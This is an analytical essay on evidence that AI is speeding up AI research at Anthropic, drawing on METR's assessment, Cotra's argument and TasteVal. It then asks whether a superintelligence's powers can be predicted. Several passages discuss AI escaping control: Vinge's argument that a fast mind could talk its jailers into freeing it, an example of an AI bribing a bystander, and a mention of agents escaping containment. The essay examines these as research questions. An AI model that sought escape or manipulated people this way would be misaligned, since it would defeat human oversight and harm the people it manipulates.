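The strongest evidence that research has become faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

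METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. When it included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes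 that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. If its pace is only 1.4 times what it was, AI's share of the gain makes research about a third faster.

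The 80% applies to the acceleration in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. So AI's contribution may have grown during the year even if the total speed-up did not, because AI may have replaced a boost from something else.

New training methods are one such factor. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, starting around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. It found no acceleration in the fourth, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This is possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks, although Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure. Scores can therefore rise faster because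 developers have begun training for the kind of task a benchmark contains. METR's estimate has the same problem because it covers only well-specified tasks, and the link to messier work is uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because publishing it might help competitors. METR's staff saw that evidence and still did not all agree, and they say that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

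Anthropic's estimate was similar to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is hardly different from two, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold, so it mattered that the company described the speed-up as less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

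This evidence makes it likely that Anthropic improves its models at well-specified tasks faster than it used to, and fairly likely that AI is now the main reason. It is still unclear whether the speed-up is closer to 1.3x or 3x, and there is no comparable assessment of any other company.

### How much help it takes to double the pace

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

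1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half. If total progress doubles while the contribution from compute stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments grows no faster than before, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
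3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need still more labour to keep going at the new pace.

Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times, a very uncertain figure, because the easy improvements are gone. She pictures each researcher doing ten days of work every day, which would help more than giving each one nine colleagues. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

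That agreement is only weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The square root is also an assumption. If labour counted for three-quarters of the research and experiments for a quarter, tripling the pace of methods would take a little over four times as much labour, instead of nine times as much.

If Cotra is right, her figures give some support to both sides. Sceptics expect a bottleneck in computing, which would explain why tenfold help only doubles the pace. But AI has become that helpful in a short time, and Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her third step is a reason to be careful with that extrapolation. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so AI has to become more and more helpful just to hold progress at twice the old rate, and its help could grow rapidly without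 any further speed-up.

### Shares of work and shares of code

It is well established that AI helps with AI research. In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues collected figures that AI companies had published. By August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. By September, OpenAI's systems were routinely finishing tasks that would take its staff days.

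AI's share of research work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI took over 26% of what people used to do and they spent the time saved on the remaining 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead. It could be smaller if some of AI's work is experiments that nobody would have thought worth running, or if the staff's remaining work has to wait for computers.

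Extrapolating the share is risky as well. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The share rose 26-fold in five months, but it can't quadruple again without passing 100%. The date of full automation depends on how growth slows as the share nears 100%, and the last tasks to be automated will probably be the hardest for AI. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

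The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide. At Anthropic, it rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the September paper. If a person writes a program in 100 lines and AI writes another, equally useful one in 400, AI has written 80% of the code but done only half of the programming.

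Programming is also only part of research. If a researcher spends 30% of her time writing code and AI takes over all of it, requiring none of her time, she works only about 1.4 times as fast. If her next experiment has to wait a week for computers, she may not finish it any sooner.

Counting lines of code per person has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People probably quote the amount of code so often because it is easy to measure.

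Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee their AI agents. If AI's share of the work rose sharply while computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate and models improved no faster, we would know that AI was taking over work without removing whatever was holding progress back. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped that part partway through the assessment.

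### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Lambert doubts that AI will soon match the best researchers at research judgment. That judgment includes what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of taste that concerns experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. To separate judgment from programming skill, they allowed participants only to describe experiments and read reports on them. The same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs for everyone. Each attempt could use a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to forty hours.

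The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert attempt at a task needed forty hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model reached it in twenty, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the experts, but possibly only slightly. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

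The multiplier of the leading models doubled every fourteen months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But when Jaffe and Sherburn looked only at the quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing the models used, they found no acceleration, with the models' scores relative to the experts' doubling every 14.6 months since 2023.

A model can reach a given score much faster than an expert without doing much better work, because progress on a task usually slows towards the end. Suppose an expert scores 90 points after twenty hours and 100 after forty, and a model's score is always 10% higher. The model has 99 points after twenty hours and reaches 100 soon afterwards, so its speed multiplier is almost 2 even though its work is only 10% better. Such a model would help a company a lot in repeating a known result cheaply, but much less in getting a result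 nobody has achieved.

Progress was also easier to measure on these tasks than in most research. Participants could check their scores quickly and reliably, while researchers often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress, which is the difficulty Wu raised with Patel. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test on four of the tasks without telling the models how they would be scored, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see their scores.

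Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model label 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either; 72% of them combined known components, 20% followed standard recipes and 8% changed the structure of a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. The experts were more careful about noise. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

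TasteVal is good evidence that AI has become more useful to researchers and is becoming more so in at least one important skill. It doesn't measure whether any laboratory's research has become faster. It also leaves out the skill of choosing which problem to work on, where AI may improve more slowly.

### Forecasts that depend on a growing speed-up

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The model's probability that improvements in taste alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in research on very large computing clusters as in tasks that run on one chip, and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

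The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

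A constant speed-up would account for some of this change. The start of 2029 is about 26 months after November 2026, and at double speed that much progress would take 13 months, which brings the date to December 2027. But the group's earlier forecasts presumably allowed for some acceleration already, so a doubled pace should not simply halve the remaining time. And for AI to go from matching the best AI researchers to being superior at virtually everything within weeks or months, the speed-up would have to keep growing.

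In September 2026, Ramez Naam concluded that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the loop falls short, but by much less. Small changes in their inputs would close the gap they found, but would not close one as large as Naam's.

Conclusions like these depend on which years a forecaster uses. A curve fitted mostly to the period when people did nearly all the research might not show a change that began in late 2025. In TasteVal, for example, a single trend from 2023 to 2026 fits the multipliers noticeably worse than two trends that meet in December 2025. But a forecaster who fits a curve to the last ten months could just as easily mistake a temporary burst for a permanent change.

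### How to tell whether the speed-up is growing

METR's estimate can't show whether the pace is still rising, because it is an average over a year. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain ten points a year and gained twenty in the past year. If they gained ten in each half of the year, the pace doubled once and then held steady, but if they gained seven and then thirteen, it was still rising when METR measured it. Precise enough measurements of each half would distinguish these cases, but the confidence interval for the whole year already runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and it would be wider for each half.

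METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to think the speed-up could grow, though Anthropic redacted the details.

Better measures of progress would help, because the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated and may soon be unable to register large gains. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. He published OpenAI's record of it in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A company can't improve its pretraining loss by using reinforcement learning to train models for benchmarks. But pretraining loss also misses the real skills that models gain from reinforcement learning, including much of their ability in science and programming.

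Loss and benchmark scores cannot separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed in the same year, but an experiment could. Every six months, a company could choose a tenth of its research projects at random and restrict them to the AI that was available in October 2025, while giving them the same computing power for experiments as the rest. If the projects using current AI went 1.5 times as fast as the restricted ones in one round, then twice as fast, then three times as fast, the speed-up from AI would be growing. If the ratio stayed at 1.5, newer models would not be adding to the speed-up. The restricted teams would need to avoid borrowing ideas from the others, and the company would have to accept slower progress on a tenth of its projects.

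## Whether the powers of a superintelligence can be predicted

The last part of the prediction is that a superintelligence would have powers we cannot imagine. If this were literally true, no one could say anything about those powers, even that they would be great. But the people who make the claim usually say quite a lot about what a superintelligence could do, so they must mean something weaker.

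### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge came to the idea by writing fiction. The forum article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

By 1993 Vinge thought other writers had the same trouble. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even stories about travel between planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

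Vinge still made predictions about superhuman minds. He expected them to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to communicate much faster than speech allows. He also argued that nobody could keep such a mind confined. If you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, they would do only about 32 seconds' worth of thinking, by your standards, in a year. Over several years, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

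We can predict a fair amount about the speed form of superintelligence, which is a great many fast human-level minds, from what people do. Vinge found it hard to say what a mind of a better kind would be like. We can therefore predict much less if superintelligence turns out to be a new kind of mind.

### An air conditioner in 1517

Yudkowsky made the claim more precisely in MIRI's reply to Chollet. Someone in 1517 who was shown the design of a modern air conditioner would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The forum article *strong uncontainability* uses the same example, set in the tenth century. Someone then could understand the problem of keeping a house cool and might suggest running a stream through the living room. But even if they happened to imagine the exact blueprint of an air conditioner,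 they would have no reason to expect it to work.

This is a good reason to expect surprises from a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence would have powers we cannot imagine. People in 1517 could have imagined a cool house in August, but not how an air conditioner would cool it. A patient visitor could have taught them the method by switching the machine on, letting them feel the cold air and then explaining how gases behave. Nobody could teach a chimpanzee the physics, although it could feel the cold air.

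The people of 1517 had brains like ours, so the example illustrates a difference in knowledge rather than intelligence. That makes surprises more likely, because a superintelligence would only need to learn something we don't know to surprise us. But people gained the knowledge of 2017 through five centuries of experiments, and a superintelligence that had to do similar experiments might also need a long time.

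How much a superintelligence could surprise us in a field also depends on how well we understand it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, which we understand well enough to be confident that no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, and people keep discovering odd ways to influence one another, so we should expect more surprises there.

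### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess shows how someone can predict something about a mind they can't follow. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than another's, the standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score per game of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a gap of 400 points, this is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. The weaker player can therefore expect to lose a match badly, but can't say which moves will do it. Anyone who could predict all of the stronger player's moves could simply play them and would be just as strong.

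*Vingean uncertainty* explains why one of the two forecasts can be reliable when the other is not. Suppose you watch IBM's Deep Blue play chess and assign a probability to each move it might make next. If you have no idea, you can give each of twenty legal moves 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your move forecasts for the two programs are identical on each turn, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, you suspect that you have missed something, whereas you would assume the same move by RandomBlue was a blunder.

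You know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning. So, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, the more you trust its ability, the surer you are that it will win, even as you become less sure of its next move.

### Why the world is harder to forecast than chess

This reasoning relies on several features of chess that the wider world lacks, including a known goal. The rules of chess define checkmate, and everyone knows that Deep Blue is trying to achieve it, but no rules define what counts as winning in medicine or politics. If we don't know what a superintelligence is trying to do, we can only say that it will probably come closer to achieving its goal than we would in its place.

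A rating also depends on a record of past results. The 400-point gap summarises two players' results in many games, and it doesn't predict how they would do at poker. Nobody has a record of superintelligences running hospitals. Forecasters could build up such a record field by field, but only for tasks that AI systems have already tried.

How well we can predict a player's powers also depends on the options open to it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, unless it can get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch that person in the face. It also notes that a novice can't predict a chess program's moves but knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. Once an AI can send emails and hire people, we no longer have a complete list of the actions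 open to it.

Chess players also start with equal pieces. A player rated 400 points above their opponent might well lose if they started without a queen. An AI that owned no factories and had no legal right to sign contracts would similarly start a long way behind. How quickly it could catch up would depend partly on how much people chose to give it.

Even where all these conditions hold, a rating predicts who will win but not by how much. Suppose engineers compare chips designed by an AI with chips designed by the best human team, and the AI's chips are faster in 91 comparisons out of 100. We can be fairly confident that the AI's next chip will be faster too, even if we can't follow its design. But the AI's chips might be 1% faster or ten times as fast. Claims that a superintelligence would have vast powers therefore need separate evidence about the size of its advantage.

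### Chimpanzees, brains and culture

The comparison with chimpanzees is supposed to provide that evidence. Chollet complained that believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky answered that this described humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. Our brains are only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and have much the same basic design. If such a modest difference gave us so much more power, another modest difference might put a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

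The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* offers a different explanation. Humans have complex language, so they can exchange ideas and build up knowledge over generations. We may otherwise be only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. If so, the result would be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", because language would be an advantage that a machine could not gain a second time.

Accumulating discoveries can produce a huge difference on its own. Imagine two equally clever species that each make ten useful discoveries per generation. In one species, each discovery is lost when its discoverer dies, so the species never has more than ten. The other species passes every discovery on, and after a thousand generations it has ten thousand.

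The best evidence that human powers come from culture is that they have grown enormously since people lived without writing, while human brains have changed very little. Chollet and the forum post also cite children who grew up without human company and never developed normal abilities, but this evidence is poor. One such child, known as Genie, spent her first thirteen years in isolation and at fourteen had an estimated mental age of five to eight, but she had also suffered severe abuse, which may have contributed to the delay. Yudkowsky adds that the part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in a child who grows up without light, but this doesn't mean that the ability to see is stored in the light. A brain can evolve to rely on anything its surroundings always provide.

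Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn algebra. Something about our brains lets us absorb culture and add to it. The most plausible account seems to be that a modest difference in brains let humans accumulate culture, and accumulation over thousands of generations then produced most of our advantage over chimpanzees. If so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that every further gain in intelligence brings a similar leap in power. There may be another threshold like language above our level of intelligence, but the comparison can't show whether there is.

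A commenter on the post replied that this explanation should make us expect more from AI, because copying would make machines much better than us at passing on knowledge. The post's author agreed that AIs would probably end up with most of the power on Earth if nobody restrained them, but thought the source of their advantage mattered. A civilisation of geniuses who share everything would probably resemble a much faster version of our own, so it would be easier to think about than a single mind beyond our understanding.

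### What no mind could do

We can also predict some things a superintelligence could not do. Physics sets some of the limits. As far as we know, no signal can travel faster than light, so a superintelligence on Earth that asked a robot on Mars a question would have to wait at least six minutes for the answer.

Mathematics sets other limits, and in 2026 AI systems helped to find them. Computer scientists have wondered since the late 1960s how quickly a computer can multiply two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. In October an OpenAI model found a method whose number of steps grows as *n*^(9/4), where *n* is the number of rows. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof the following month that no method can have a smaller exponent. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 in the long run. Even a superintelligence with faster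 chips could not find an algorithm with a lower growth rate.

Assumed limits are less reliable than proven ones. Many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3SAT must grow exponentially in the worst case. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions. In October an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, its running time grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). For a thousand variables that formula still gives a number with more than 160 digits, so an AI can overturn what experts believe about a limit without making the problem easier in practice.

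Limits of this kind apply to the worst cases, and a delivery company only needs a good route, not the shortest possible one. They also don't tell us how close people already are to the best achievable methods. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that we might be quite close in many kinds of thinking. A commenter objected that AI researchers had overlooked ReLU, a simple component of neural networks. A paper in *Nature* explained its merits in 2000, but the field ignored it for about a decade, and it became dominant only by 2015. The author replied that any mind with limited computing power has to skim most of what it reads, so even a very advanced AI would miss things that look obvious in hindsight. That is probably true, but ten years is unlikely to be the shortest possible delay.

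Chaos limits prediction because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Even measuring the starting position a thousand times as precisely lets you predict only about four more bounces, because four bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 625.

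In *The Power of Intelligence*, Heninger and Johnson argue that because of chaos, a superintelligence would not be omniscient. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments would extend that period, but each extra day would require much greater precision. They think chaos in the brain probably also makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely over a long time.

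One reader replied that people deal with chaos mostly by controlling things, not by predicting them. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, and an air conditioner can keep a house cool next month without anyone predicting the weather. Another reader pointed out that con artists already manipulate people fairly well without modelling their neurons. These replies seem only partly right to me, because control takes constant attention and other people can resist it, but they do mean that a limit on what a superintelligence can predict doesn't limit its power to the same degree.

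Some knowledge also takes time to collect, however fast a mind thinks. To learn what a drug does to people who take it for five years, someone has to wait five years or find a faster measurement that reliably predicts the result. A superintelligence might find such measurements, but it would have to check them against real patients at least once.

### Whether people can follow the proofs of 2026

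The AI proofs of 2026 are an early test of whether people can understand what machines discover. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its 372 results, Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had understood any of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof since about 2009. She told him the paper read as if its author were on psychedelics, and called its central construction "alien craziness".

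Just over three weeks later, she had given two talks explaining the proof. She had studied it with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. She could now identify the main new idea and sketch it for specialists in an hour, after an hour of background. Experts could therefore learn a proof that had looked alien, though she had said that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

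Something similar happened with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can gain on yes-or-no questions about random data. When Aaronson wrote about the proof on 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he admitted that he did not yet understand it. Experts already did, and four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an exposition.

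The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take longer to understand. It has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to read it. A version for people should be far shorter, because Lean spells out tiny steps that a mathematician would skip. But Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas. Mathematicians had already written proofs that hardly anyone can read. Klainerman says that the complete proof in his own work on the stability of black holes is well over two thousand pages long, and that he can think of no more important goal than a shorter one. He worries that AI produces papers much faster than people can understand them.

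So far, mathematicians are more like the people of 1517 than like chimpanzees. They didn't foresee the methods, but they can learn them, as Deutsch would expect. This is only modest evidence about superintelligence, because today's models learned mathematics largely from human work and often use methods that people already had. Mathematical results are also unusually easy to trust without understanding them, because a computer can check a proof line by line. No similar check exists for a plan to reform an economy.

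The proofs also fit the chess pattern, in which the outcome is easier to predict than the moves. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named agents escaping from containment and machines solving Millennium Prize problems as warning signs of dangerous AI. Both have now happened. Yet many of his colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent for multiplying matrices was 2, and it is 9/4. People predicted the outline decades in advance but were wrong about some of the details until the last moment. These recollections may be selective, since failed forecasts, such as Good's for 1978, are easier to forget.

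### Godlike powers

Some forecasts describe specific powers. Chalmers suggests that AI might upload every living person into a computer, and Bostrom suggests that it might become able to make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such forecasts need a measure of intelligence that will grow as claimed and whose growth would lead to the predicted powers. Transistor counts, one possible measure, have grown enormously, but computers have not gained power over the world in proportion. If we measure intelligence by that power instead, enormous growth would have the predicted effects, but we have little evidence that it will happen.

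In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls talk of AI more capable than anything we can conceive a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid technical details. His criticism is fair when people use such talk to dismiss an objection. If a critic says that drug trials take years, replying that a superintelligence would find a way we can't imagine doesn't answer the objection. It might find one, but if we can't imagine its methods, we can't be confident that they exist.

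In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), himself a sceptic, argues that other sceptics claim too much. He separates the direction of a forecast from its speed and scale, and says the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the resulting changes more gradual than believers expect. He doesn't regard any of these arguments as decisive. He also notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it then did.

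Williams is probably right about the direction of change, but that alone doesn't show that AI will have godlike powers. "AI will speed up the discovery of drugs" is true whether the speed-up is twofold or a thousandfold. One forecast he mentions, that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, does state a size, and we have some idea of how much can change in a century. Someone in 1926 could have predicted that people would live longer and calculate faster by 2026 without being able to describe an antibiotic or a transistor.
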